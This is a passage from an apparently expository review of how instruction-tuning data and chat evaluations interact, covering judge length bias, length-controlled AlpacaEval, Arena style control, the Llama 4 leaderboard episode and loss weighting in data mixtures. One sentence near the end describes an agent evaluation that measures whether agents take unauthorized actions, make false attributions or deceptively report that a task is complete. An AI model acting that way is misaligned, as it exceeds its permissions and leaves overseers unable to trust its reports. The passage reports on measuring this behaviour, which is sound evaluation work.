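GPT-4's judgments closely followed answer length. Across the 13-billion-parameter models, the win rate had a correlation of 0.96 with the average number of different tokens in a model's answers. Wang and colleagues also built a dummy judge that always picks the answer with more different tokens. Its win rates were generally higher than GPT-4's but accounted for 91% of the variation in them. Wang and colleagues don't think GPT-4 merely counts tokens, and a correlation across about a dozen models can't show that it does, since better training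 data may also produce fuller answers. Still, win rates that follow token counts this closely are poor evidence about the effect of domain, and later win-rate tests correct for length.

Human ratings mostly agreed with the automatic tests, with one exception. Eighteen annotators, all researchers or students, judged answers to 332 requests, marking each answer as acceptable or not and then choosing the more helpful of two. A 7-billion-parameter model tuned on the Human+GPT mixture had a higher AlpacaEval win rate than a 65-billion-parameter model tuned on the human mixture (48.6% against 43.4%), but the annotators found more of the larger model's answers acceptable. GPT-4, which judges AlpacaEval, apparently preferred the smaller model's style even though that model gave more unacceptable answers. People might have shared this preference, since the annotators never compared these two models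 side by side. The annotators also agreed with each other more often on acceptability (84%) than on preference (72%, counting half for a tie).

### What the mixtures gained and lost

The Human mixture combines Flan V2, CoT, Dolly and Open Assistant. The Human+GPT mixture adds GPT4-Alpaca, Code-Alpaca and ShareGPT. Wang and colleagues joined the datasets without tuning their proportions.

The Human+GPT mixture had the best average over six tests, 45.2, against 42.0 for ShareGPT alone. It kept CoT's math score and nearly all of Flan V2's scores on MMLU and TyDi QA. But its win rate was 14 points below ShareGPT's, and the human mixture's was 23 points below Open Assistant's. Academic answers may weaken the chat style a model learns, since academic examples make up about 80% of the human mixture and 41% of Human+GPT. This is a guess, because there are only two mixtures and they differ in several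 ways.

The mixture's lead in average score was also much smaller on a larger model. At 65 billion parameters, Human+GPT averaged 56.7 and ShareGPT 56.3. ShareGPT now led on MMLU, programming and win rate, and its average was lowered mainly by a score of 31.6 on TyDi QA, where long answers lose points.

### Same prompts, different answers on newer models

The Alpaca pair differed in both the author and the length of the answers. Later experiments are better-controlled versions of this test on newer base models. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, took 350,400 instructions with at least two answers each in the public training data of Tülu 3 and OLMo 2. For each instruction, they kept the answer that the untuned model gave the highest probability. They compared training on these answers with training on the answers from the original SFT data.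 The win rates come from AlpacaEval 2, which has a stronger opponent.

| Base model | Answers | Win rate | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 5.5% | 64.1 | 20.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Most probable | 15.2% | 64.5 | 32.1 |
| Mistral 7B | Original | 5.3% | 57.0 | 14.4 |
| Mistral 7B | Most probable | 13.9% | 59.2 | 24.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Original | 7.8% | 74.1 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Most probable | 20.4% | 73.3 | 60.0 |

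With the prompts fixed, the win rate more than doubled on all three models, while MMLU scores barely changed. Scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose by 9 to 12 points, which fits the 2023 finding that math depends on how answers show their reasoning. Llama's win rate also doubled after a correction for length, from 7.1% to 14.8%. Choosing probable answers accounts for only part of this gain, because the pool included winning answers from preference data, and picking at random from it already gave Llama a win rate of 10.8%.

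These experiments also suggest that the strongest available model is not always the best source of answers. In a separate test on coding, math and logic, Zhang and colleagues kept only answers that reached the right result. Qwen2.5 averaged 42.9 after training on answers from Llama 3.1 405B, the strongest model they used, and 56.7 after training on the most probable answers from several models. In a chat comparison with Mistral 7B, answers from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma gave a higher win rate than answers from Llama 405B (20.2% against 17.0%). *Stronger Models are NOT Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* (2024) reports the same pattern and attributes it to how compatible the answers are with the base model.

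Data close to the base model does not always help, though. When Zhang and colleagues tuned Llama 3.1 8B on answers from an already tuned copy of the model, its average score on the coding and math tests fell from 36.8 to 29.4. They attribute the drop to a loss of variety.

Even with fixed prompts, it is hard to change only one property of an answer. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) compares two versions of a model, one trained on long raw answers and the other on short, restyled answers that hedged less. The restyling had side effects on the model's behavior. To test whether length caused them, the researchers trained a third version on raw answers cut to the length of the restyled ones. Its results fell between the other two, so neither length nor style alone explained the effects. Cutting the answers had also changed their content, because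 it kept the opening, which tends to state a position, and removed the later part, where questions and qualifications tend to appear.

### Whether the 2023 pattern still holds

The experiments with fixed prompts support half of the pattern, because changing the answers still affects win rates far more than exam scores on newer models. The other half, that academic data does best on exams, looks weaker. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models and report results for ten base models, including Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They trained each model on 1,000 examples from one of ten datasets. FLAN data lowered scores on most of their 12 benchmarks. The exception was Natural Questions, a dataset whose training questions are included in FLAN. Two general chat datasets, Alpaca and UltraChat, improved scores fairly consistently,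 while LIMA did not help much.

This fits a 2023 result from Dettmers and colleagues, in which tuning on FLAN raised the untuned LLaMA's MMLU score by 9.4 points at 7 billion parameters and by 0.5 at 65 billion. Academic data adds less when the base model is already good at exam questions. The two studies are not directly comparable, because Harada and colleagues used far fewer examples and only nine of FLAN's source datasets. The models Harada and colleagues tested also date from 2024 or earlier and have at most 9 billion parameters, so their results may not carry over to the largest models of 2026.

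Harada and colleagues also found that the dataset property that best predicted improvement was low perplexity, which means that the base model already predicts the text well. Similarity of subject between the training data and the test was a weaker predictor, although math data did help with math and code data with code. Mean length correlated only modestly with improvement. Most of their benchmarks have right answers, so these results give little evidence about whether similar subjects help with open-ended requests.

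Training a capable base model on data from a subject can even lower its scores in that subject. In *Synthesis by Design* (2025), most of the math datasets tested lowered the math scores of Qwen-2 7B. Training on the researchers' own dataset reduced its MATH score from 46.2% to 39.7%. On 9.1% of all the problems, the model went from right to wrong, so it must have gone from wrong to right on only about 2.6%. The researchers attribute the loss to forgetting and observe that the tuned model's answers were more constrained and focused only on the immediate problem.

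### Forgetting caused by answer style

Forgetting doesn't require wrong answers. Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, prove that style alone can cause it in a simplified model. Each prompt is a vector $x$ with one of two possible correct answers, and each answer has $M$ phrasings, much as "4", "four" and "The answer is 4" all express the same thing. The model scores every phrasing $a$ and outputs the one with the highest score:

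$$s(a, x) = \langle \alpha_{c(a)}, x \rangle + \langle \beta_a, x \rangle$$

Here $c(a)$ is the answer that phrasing $a$ expresses. The weights $\alpha$ represent what the model has learned about which answer is correct, and $\beta$ represents its preferences among phrasings. The training answers are always correct, but they use some phrasings more than others. Let $\rho(a)$ be the share of phrasing $a$ among the training examples with that answer. If the model starts without any preference, so that $\beta = 0$, one SFT step of size $\eta$ changes it on average by

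$$\Delta\beta_a = \eta\left(\rho(a) - \frac{1}{M}\right)\left(\frac{1}{2}\mu \pm \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,u\right)$$

where $u$ is the direction that determines the correct answer, with a plus sign for one answer and a minus sign for the other, and $\mu$ is the average prompt of the new task. A phrasing with more than its even share, $1/M$, gains weight. The term with $\mu$ causes the trouble, because it changes the phrasing's score in a direction that has nothing to do with which answer is correct.

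For example, suppose the training data always word one answer the same way but alternate between two wordings of the other. On a borderline prompt, the model might give the first answer's only wording a probability of 40% and each of the second answer's wordings 30%. If the second answer is correct, the model gets it wrong because it picks the most probable wording, even though the second answer has a total probability of 60%.

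Liang and colleagues show that a model that starts with perfect accuracy will make such errors on both the old task and the new one, at least over a limited stretch of training. This requires a nonzero $\mu$ and data whose skew toward one phrasing is stronger for one answer than for the other. Reinforcement learning avoids the problem here because it rewards every phrasing of the correct answer equally, so $\beta$ stays at zero. Their evidence consists of proofs and simulations with two answers and single-token phrasings, so the size of the effect in a real chat model is unknown.

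The wording of prompts can also affect forgetting. *Training Prompt Matters* (2026) tuned Llama 2 and Qwen3 models on training prompts that had been paraphrased without changing their meaning. The choice of paraphrase hardly affected scores on the task being trained, but it significantly affected scores on earlier tasks and unseen ones. A developer who checks only the target task would miss this. The paper did not vary the domain, so it doesn't show how much a change of subject would matter if the answers kept the same style.

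Some apparent forgetting is a change in how a model presents its answer. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) describes models with extra pretraining on a narrow domain that seemed to have forgotten a great deal when tested with a chat-style prompt. Many had replied in code, which made the answer hard to find, and the measured loss was much smaller when the prompt included worked examples. If a score falls after tuning, it is worth repeating the test with worked examples before concluding that the model has lost the ability.

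## Why a win rate depends on the prompts and the judge

A win rate is an average over one set of requests, against one opponent, as decided by one judge. Changing any of the three can change the same model's win rate. The opponent alone can make a big difference. In 2023, a model that Wang and colleagues tuned on Alpaca data won 21.9% of its comparisons with text-davinci-003. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the original Alpaca model won 2.6% against GPT-4 Turbo, the opponent in AlpacaEval 2. The original Alpaca model is smaller and was scored by a newer judge, but the stronger opponent probably explains most of the drop.

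At least every model on a leaderboard like AlpacaEval's faces the same opponent. The mix of requests is easier to overlook.

### How the mix of requests changes the result

Suppose a test contains several types of request. The overall win rate $W$ is

$$W = \sum_k p_k \, w_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of prompts of type $k$ and $w_k$ is the model's win rate on that type. Fine-tuning changes the $w_k$, while whoever builds the test chooses the $p_k$.

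In the invented example below, a chat-tuned model does well on open-ended requests and badly on question answering. Test A contains about the same share of each as the prompts from InstructGPT's customers, with classification counted as question answering. Test B might represent a service that looks up facts in company documents.

| Type of request | Win rate | Share in test A | Share in test B |
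|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 60% | 57% | 10% |
| Question answering | 40% | 18% | 80% |
| Everything else | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| **Overall win rate** | | **53.9%** | **43.0%** |

The same model beats its opponent on test A and loses on test B. With these win rates, it wins overall whenever open-ended requests outnumber questions. Two developers comparing these models could therefore be right to choose different ones if their users send different mixes of prompts.

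A developer who knows the win rate on each type of prompt can estimate the win rate for their own product by weighting each type by its share of the product's prompts. The estimate will be rough, because each type has fewer prompts than the whole test. If 18% of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts were questions, the win rate on questions would come from about 145 prompts and have a margin of error of about 8 points. Quality can also vary within a broad type. For example, a model that writes good poems may write poor cover letters, though both are open-ended tasks.

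Each public test has its own mix of prompts. AlpacaEval's prompts represent how people used a web demo of the Alpaca model. Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena) is a website where visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), its users skew towards developers, so it may get more puzzles and math problems than most products do. The site also caps prompts at 12,000 characters, so it can't test work on long documents.

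The Arena's mix of prompts also changes over time. Singh and colleagues found that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model that is good at Russian could have climbed the leaderboard over that period without improving. They also simulated a site whose battles shift from one kind of task to another. When they removed one of four models halfway through, the final ranking changed because the removed model's record reflected only the earlier mix.

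### Training on data from the test's own source

If training data works better when it resembles the test, a model should do better after training on more data from the test's source. Singh and colleagues tested this with a 7-billion-parameter base model from Cohere, where many of them work. They fine-tuned it three times, changing only the share of examples that came from Chatbot Arena. The rest came from Cohere's mix of instruction-following, multilingual, math and programming data. Each run used about 166,000 examples, in 1,300 steps of 128.

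The models answered the prompts in ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult English prompts from Arena users. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to the same prompt.

| Share of Arena data | ArenaHard win rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Most of the gain came from the first 30%, which added 19 points, while the next 40% added 7. With 500 prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the first increase is clearly real and the second is less certain. The researchers trained only once on each mixture. They did not tune the mixture or the training settings, and they regard the gain as a lower bound on what Arena data could do.

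Singh and colleagues see this as evidence that developers can overfit to the Arena, since the gains did not carry over to MMLU. But MMLU is a poor test of overfitting to the Arena, because better chat data often raise a win rate without changing exam scores. It would be more useful to test the model on open-ended requests from another source, such as a company's own users. If the model improved on those too, that would mean it had become a better assistant in general.

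A gain that appeared only on Arena prompts would be overfitting if the model had learned things specific to the test prompts. If the gain held for new requests of the same kind, it would be the expected benefit of domain match, and useful to a developer whose users resembled the Arena's.

Repeated prompts make that possible. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-turn conversations that the Arena had sent to Cohere's models. Removing duplicates cut the number of prompts by about 20% on average. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025, and 9% had an exact or very close match. Singh and colleagues call ArenaHard held out, but they do not mention removing near-duplicates of its prompts from the training data when describing the experiment.

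If 9% of the ArenaHard prompts had a near-duplicate in the training data, those duplicates could explain only a minority of the gain. Even if training raised the win rate on those prompts from 23.5% to 100%, the overall win rate would rise by about 7 points, and the actual rise was 26. More than a third of the test prompts would need a near-duplicate to explain the full rise. The true overlap is unknown. It could be higher than 9% if the training data covered many months, or lower because ArenaHard's prompts were selected for difficulty.

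The answers are a bigger obstacle to attributing the gain to the prompts. Singh and colleagues describe the Arena data only as samples from battles. If the answers came from those battles, various chat models wrote them, possibly including some much stronger than a 7-billion-parameter model. Zhang and colleagues more than doubled win rates by changing only the answers, so better answers could have produced much of this gain too. To separate the two effects, one model could write new answers to both the Arena and Cohere prompts. If training on the Arena data still produced a higher win rate, the difference would be due to the prompts.

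The judge, GPT-4o, may also have favored a style close to its own if OpenAI's models wrote many of the Arena answers. Longer answers may have raised the win rate too, and Singh and colleagues don't mention correcting for length.

LMArena, the company that runs Chatbot Arena, objected to the experiment for a different reason. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the claim that Arena data can improve performance on Chatbot Arena by 112%, the relative increase from 23.5% to 49.9%. It points out that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 prompts and a model as judge, with no human votes, and concludes that the experiment is "not representative of Chatbot Arena."

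This is a fair objection to any claim about the live leaderboard, though the paper's abstract gives the 112% as a gain on ArenaHard. Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with the Arena's. But that correlation comes from models built in many different ways, and it may not hold for a model trained on Arena data. LMArena does not dispute the ArenaHard numbers. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since Cohere competes on the leaderboard that LMArena runs.

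The experiment is still good evidence that data from the same source as a test can nearly double a win rate when that data makes up less than a third of the training mix. It provides little evidence about academic data, because the 0% mixture already contained general instruction data.

### What judges reward besides content

The table shows how four models did on AlpacaEval's prompts against GPT-4 Turbo when Dubois and colleagues used three different judges.

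| Judge | Claude 3 Opus | Mistral Large | GPT-4 (June 2023) | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4% | 32.7% | 30.2% | 19.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3% | 28.2% | 20.5% | 16.7% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 45.5% | 34.3% | 28.9% |

All three judges ranked the models in the same order, so none placed its own answers higher than the other judges did. But the win rates varied a lot between judges, from 28% to 46% for Mistral Large. Comparing win rates from two papers that used different judges is therefore risky, even if the prompts and the opponent are the same.

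Judges also reward length. Dubois and colleagues added one sentence to GPT-4 Turbo's prompts and compared its answers with those it gave without the sentence. When the sentence asked for as much detail as possible, GPT-4 Turbo won 64.3% of the time. When it asked for a concise answer with all the necessary information, it won 22.9%. That 41-point difference within one model is larger than the gap between most pairs of models in the table. Some of this preference may be reasonable, since detailed answers contain more information. AlpacaEval's designers originally didn't correct for length because people showed a similar preference in their data. Once the test became a public leaderboard, developers could exploit the preference.

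Dubois and colleagues correct for length with a logistic regression. It predicts the probability that the judge prefers model $m$ to the opponent $b$ on instruction $x$:

$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The first term, $\theta_m - \theta_b$, is the difference in general strength between the two models. The second term adjusts for length, where $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference in length, and $\phi_{m,b}$ is how much that difference affects the judge. The tanh function levels off, so an answer that is already much longer gains little from further padding. The last term adjusts for difficulty, where $\gamma_x$ is the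 difficulty of the instruction for the opponent and $\psi_m - \psi_b$ allows the two models to respond differently to difficulty.

Length-Controlled AlpacaEval fits a regression to the judge's preferences, sets the length term to zero, and averages the predicted probabilities over the 805 instructions. The average estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the opponent's.

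For example, a model might have a strength term of −0.4, a length coefficient of 1 and an instruction-difficulty term of 0. If its answer is one standard deviation longer than the opponent's, the length term is $\tanh(1) \approx 0.76$. The terms add up to 0.36, which gives a 59% chance of winning. Without the length term, the chance is 40%, so the model is favored only because its answer is longer.

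The correction reduced the swing in GPT-4 Turbo's win rate from 41 points to 10 (between 41.9% and 51.6%). The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as GPT-4 Turbo's, went from 15.8% to 30.2% and rose 20 places on the leaderboard. The models that lost most were open models trained with RLHF. This fits the suspicion that their developers had, deliberately or not, trained them to suit the judge's preference for long answers.

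Across 38 models, the correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, though the improvement is not quite conclusive (p = 0.07). Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that the Arena is also an imperfect standard, because its voters may focus on surface features too.

A developer can still game the corrected score. In one test attack, Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters except where an answer was much better than the opponent's and about as long. The regression then attributed the losses to length, so the corrected win rate was 25.9%, while the raw win rate was 3.7%. Adding a penalty on large values of $\phi_{m,b}$ lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%. A simpler way to change the score is to ask the model for longer or shorter answers. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) describes a version of Llama 3 8B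 trained to obey length limits, whose corrected win rate varied between 23% and 29% depending on the requested length.

The length correction also estimates how answers would compare if they were equally long, which may not suit the target use. On a phone, a short answer may be better because it is short, and neither the raw nor the corrected win rate reflects that advantage. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* recommends stating the desired length in the prompt, so that the judge can check whether each answer meets it.

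Length is only one of the features that affect a judge's preferences. *Style Outweighs Substance* compared model judges' preferences with more concrete measures of alignment and found no correlation between the two.

### Style control on the Arena

Human voters have similar tastes. *Does style matter?* (LMSYS, 2024) describes style control, a way to correct Chatbot Arena's rankings for the style of answers. The site normally ranks models with Bradley–Terry, a logistic regression in which one model's chance of beating another depends only on the difference in their strengths. On the Arena's scale, a lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning. Style control adds four terms to the regression, for differences between the two answers in length and in the numbers of lists, headers and bold passages.

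Each term uses the difference between the two answers divided by their total, because 20 extra tokens matter more in a short answer. The relative difference is 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520. LMSYS then normalizes these differences so that the coefficients are comparable.

| Terms in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
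| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

When the regression includes all four terms, one unit of extra length raises a 50% chance of winning to 56%, while one unit of extra lists gives less than 51%. The formatting coefficients are much larger when the regression leaves out length. Long answers tend to contain more formatting, so the formatting terms then include part of the effect of length.

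The style correction changed the ranks of several models substantially. Grok 2 mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. On difficult prompts alone, Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th, so its rank depended on both the prompts and whether style was controlled for. Formatting mattered more for some models than its small coefficients suggest. Controlling only for length moved Claude 3 Opus up 2 places, and controlling only for formatting moved it up 8.

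LMSYS warns that the analysis is observational. A worked-out explanation makes an answer longer and may also make it better. If it does, style control discounts a real improvement in quality. Randomized trials could separate the effect of length from the effect of quality, and LMSYS said it hoped to run some.

### The Llama 4 episode

Meta's release of Llama 4 in April 2025 shows how tuning a model for voters can raise its leaderboard rank. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) reported that an "experimental chat version" of its Maverick model had scored 1417 on LMArena, which put it in second place. Meta released a different version to the public, which ranked 32nd when LMArena added it to the leaderboard a few days later, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

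LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles. The model's answers were consistently long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena wrote in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference." LMArena also said it would update its policies.

Style control moved the experimental model only from second to fifth, so length and formatting seem to explain little of the gap between it and the released version. Voters may have liked things the four terms do not measure, such as the emoticons or a friendly tone, or the answers may have been better in substance. Ranks also exaggerate the gap, because many models have nearly the same score. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extends style control to the number of emojis and how positive or negative an answer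 sounds.

Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that the company had trained on test sets and attributed uneven quality to early problems in running the models. Training on test sets isn't needed to produce this pattern, since a model can learn voters' tastes without seeing their prompts in advance. Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

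Meta had also tested many versions in private. Singh and colleagues identified 27 of its unreleased models on the Arena before the launch. A developer who tests many models and publishes the best score benefits from luck. For the best of 50 equally good models with 3,000 votes each, Singh and colleagues calculate a gain of about 18 points, while LMArena calculates about 11. Either gain would raise the chance of beating an equally good opponent by only about 2 percentage points. If the models differ in quality, the gain is larger, and collecting more votes does not remove it.

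LMArena argues that such a gain is legitimate because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That makes sense if the developer releases the model it chose and its users want what Arena voters want. Meta did not meet the first condition, because it published the score of one model and released another.

### Chat evaluations in 2026

In 2026, Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes. It has separate leaderboards for text, web development, search, documents, images and agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps). After analyzing more than 250,000 programming prompts, Arena wrote that combined leaderboards "obscure key performance differences" and added separate rankings for the main kinds of front-end work. Another analysis, Arena Expert, compares models on general and expert prompts. A developer with a particular use in mind will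 learn more from the ranking closest to that use than from the overall one.

The order at the top of a leaderboard can depend on very few votes. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) found that reversing 3 carefully chosen votes, or deleting 5, in a public set of 57,477 Arena votes was enough to change which model came first. Random changes barely affected the overall ranking, so the finding mainly concerns close contests and deliberate manipulation. Across the paper's datasets, putting one model ahead of another by more than the margin of error took about 13 times as many changes as just putting it ahead.

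Some newer evaluations measure how agents behave instead of which answer people prefer, so length and formatting should affect them less. Arena's *Product Changelog* describes an Alignment Index, introduced in October 2026, that measures whether agents take unauthorized actions, make false attributions or deceptively report that a task is complete. The agent leaderboard also scores how reliably a model uses the command line, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.

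Evaluations with a fixed set of prompts and a model as judge are still useful to researchers who cannot collect thousands of votes. Zhang and colleagues used one of these, AlpacaEval 2, in 2025. Since July 2026, the Arena has also offered an automatic evaluation, AutoEvals, which ranks models with reward models based on millions of Arena users' preferences. These reward models may have learned the users' taste for long, formatted answers as well as their judgment of content.

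## Mixing academic and chat data

Academic data tends to raise benchmark scores and chat data tends to raise win rates, so most open recipes now use both. One model can get much of both benefits because a fairly small amount of chat data changes how it answers. Measuring how much of each kind a mixture contains is harder than it looks, since a hundred short answers can affect training less than ten long ones.

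### How far 1,000 chat examples go

Zhou and colleagues built LIMA to test their "superficial alignment hypothesis", the idea that a model learns almost all its knowledge and skills in pretraining, and that later tuning mostly teaches it which format and style to use with people. If so, a small set of chat examples should be enough to teach the style, and the rest of a mixture can serve other purposes.

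"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples and had people compare the resulting model, also called LIMA, with other models on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answers equal to or better than text-davinci-003's on 65% of prompts, Google's Bard's on 58%, Claude's on 46% and GPT-4's on 43%. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a LLaMA model of the same size trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

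The test prompts suited LIMA. Members of the team wrote 230 of the 300, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge significant contact between them and the colleagues who wrote training prompts. To test LIMA on less familiar requests, they graded its answers to 20 prompts in formats that didn't closely resemble any in the training data. They rated 45% of these answers excellent and failed 20%. In a random sample of 50 answers, the figures were 50% and 12%. The results are encouraging, but 20 prompts are too few to rule out a substantial drop.

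### LIMIT's test of both kinds

The LIMA paper did not report exam scores, so Jha and colleagues compared models on exams in *LIMIT*. They tuned two open models from MosaicML, MPT-7B and MPT-30B, on the LIMA dataset, on short-answer data, or on both.

The short-answer data came from two MosaicML datasets, Instruct-v1 and Instruct-v3, and only the second contains converted academic datasets. Instruct-v1, used for the 7B model, has 59,300 examples. About 15,000 come from Dolly, and the rest are opening exchanges between crowd workers and Anthropic's models. Instruct-v3, used for the 30B model, has 56,200 examples. Of these, 61% come from the same sources as Instruct-v1, and 39% are academic, mostly questions about long passages and math problems with worked solutions. The 7B experiment therefore mainly compares short assistant answers with long ones, while the 30B experiment comes closer to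 comparing academic data with chat data.

The benchmark column averages 34 tests in five categories, on a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100. The last column shows how often GPT-4 preferred a model's answers on LIMA's 300 test prompts to those of the LIMA-only model of the same size.

| Base model | Training data | Benchmark average | Reading comprehension | Preferred to the LIMA-only model |
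|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPT-7B | None | 33.3 | 38.0 | – |
| MPT-7B | LIMA (1,000) | 34.1 | 37.2 | – |
| MPT-7B | 5,000 from Instruct-v1 | 35.6 | 41.7 | 40.9% |
| MPT-7B | All of Instruct-v1 | 36.0 | 43.4 | 45.3% |
| MPT-7B | LIMA and 5,000 from Instruct-v1 | 34.9 | 40.7 | 65.1% |
| MPT-30B | None | 42.9 | 48.4 | – |
| MPT-30B | LIMA (1,000) | 43.9 | 45.6 | – |
| MPT-30B | 1,000 from Instruct-v3 | 46.6 | 58.2 | 20.5% |
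| MPT-30B | All of Instruct-v3 | 46.1 | 60.2 | 39.3% |
| MPT-30B | LIMA and 1,000 from Instruct-v3 | 45.2 | 51.2 | 46.7% |

At 30B, 1,000 Instruct examples beat LIMA by 2.7 points on the benchmarks, and reading comprehension accounts for 2.5 of those points. This looks like a benefit of domain match, since Instruct-v3 has thousands of questions about passages. Answer style probably explains some of it, because SQuAD, one of the reading tests, counts an answer only if it begins with the reference answer. But the score also rose on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages, where wordiness doesn't affect the score because scoring compares the probabilities of the two permitted answers. The untuned model scored 75.7% on BoolQ, compared with 85.2% after tuning on Instruct and 75.3% after tuning on LIMA.

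The mixtures are a compromise. Jha and colleagues describe the mixtures' benchmark averages as very close to those of the full Instruct sets, but each mixture kept only about half of its Instruct subset's lead over LIMA. On preferences, the margin of error is up to about 6 points, so the 30B mixture roughly tied with LIMA alone, while the 7B mixture clearly beat it.

The mixed model's win at 7B may be due as much to longer training as to the mixture. It trained for 500 steps, while the LIMA-only model stopped after about 83 (4,000 training items, counting repeats, at 48 per step), and the first 50 of those were a warm-up at reduced learning rates. Jha and colleagues chose when to stop by benchmark score, which may not be the best point for chat. Zhou and colleagues took their own LIMA model from later in training, between the 5th and 10th pass through the data. A fairer test would have trained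 the LIMA-only model for as many steps as the mixed one.

Jha and colleagues conclude that a dataset's composition matters more than its size. This holds on their benchmarks, where the 30B model did as well with 1,000 Instruct examples as with 56,200. But the full set did much better on preferences (39.3% against 20.5%), so size, or the longer training that came with it, still made a difference.

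The researchers also tested the models on 300 prompts from Instruct-v3, which should have favored the Instruct models because the prompts matched their training domain. GPT-4 still preferred the LIMA models to the models trained only on Instruct data, and at 30B it preferred LIMA to the mixture 66.9% of the time. LIMA's answers tended to be longer and bulleted, and the researchers did not correct for length. GPT-4 may favor that style regardless of the request, so this result is weak evidence of what works for users who want a short answer to a question about a document.

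### Why counting examples misleads

LIMA made up only a sixth of the 7B mixture's examples, but its answers are so long that it supplied much more of the text the model learned to write. In general, if a mixture has $N_A$ examples from one source with a mean answer length of $\ell_A$ tokens, and $N_B$ from another with mean length $\ell_B$, the first source's share of the answer tokens is

$$\frac{N_A\,\ell_A}{N_A\,\ell_A + N_B\,\ell_B}$$

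In a mixture with equal numbers of single-turn examples from ShareGPT and Flan V2, ShareGPT supplies 92% of the answer tokens, as calculated earlier. If each ShareGPT conversation instead has three replies of the same length, and all of them count toward the loss, its share rises to 97%. In a single-turn mixture, Flan V2 would need about 11.5 examples for each ShareGPT example to supply half the answer tokens.

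In LIMA, a source's share of the examples also differs from its share of the answer text. The 200 wikiHow articles, at about 1,800 tokens each, make up 20% of the examples but roughly half of the answer text. The 50 Super-NaturalInstructions items make up 5% of the examples but less than 1% of the answer text.

Whether these shares matter depends on how the training software averages the loss. Take a batch of two answers with $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ tokens, and let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be the total loss on each. The software can average over tokens or over examples:

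$$L_{\text{token}} = \frac{S_1 + S_2}{\ell_1 + \ell_2}, \qquad L_{\text{example}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{S_1}{\ell_1} + \frac{S_2}{\ell_2}\right)$$

The first formula weights every token equally, so ShareGPT gets 92% of the weight in the equal mixture. The second weights every example equally, so ShareGPT gets 50%, and one Flan token counts as much as 11.5 ShareGPT tokens. If a developer had added 11.5 Flan examples per ShareGPT example to balance the tokens, the second formula would give Flan 92% of the weight.

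Developers can switch from weighting tokens equally to weighting examples equally without meaning to. When a batch is too large for memory, software processes it in pieces and averages their losses. If each piece holds one example, every example then counts equally, regardless of its length. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) traced a performance gap between their models and ones trained with other software largely to this problem. They fixed it by summing the loss instead of averaging it, which weights all tokens equally, and adjusting the learning rate. Equal token weights generally gave better scores on their early mixtures, though they don't report separate effects on chat and academic tasks.

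A source's weight in the loss is only a rough guide to its influence. Many tokens in a long answer are easy to predict, so they change the model little, while the first token of a short answer may decide whether the answer is right. In the 2023 Human+GPT mixture, academic data probably supplied less than a tenth of the answer tokens, yet the mixture had a lower win rate than ShareGPT alone. Other parts of the mixture may have caused the lower win rate, but a source with few tokens may still do harm.

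### From Llama 2 to Tülu 3

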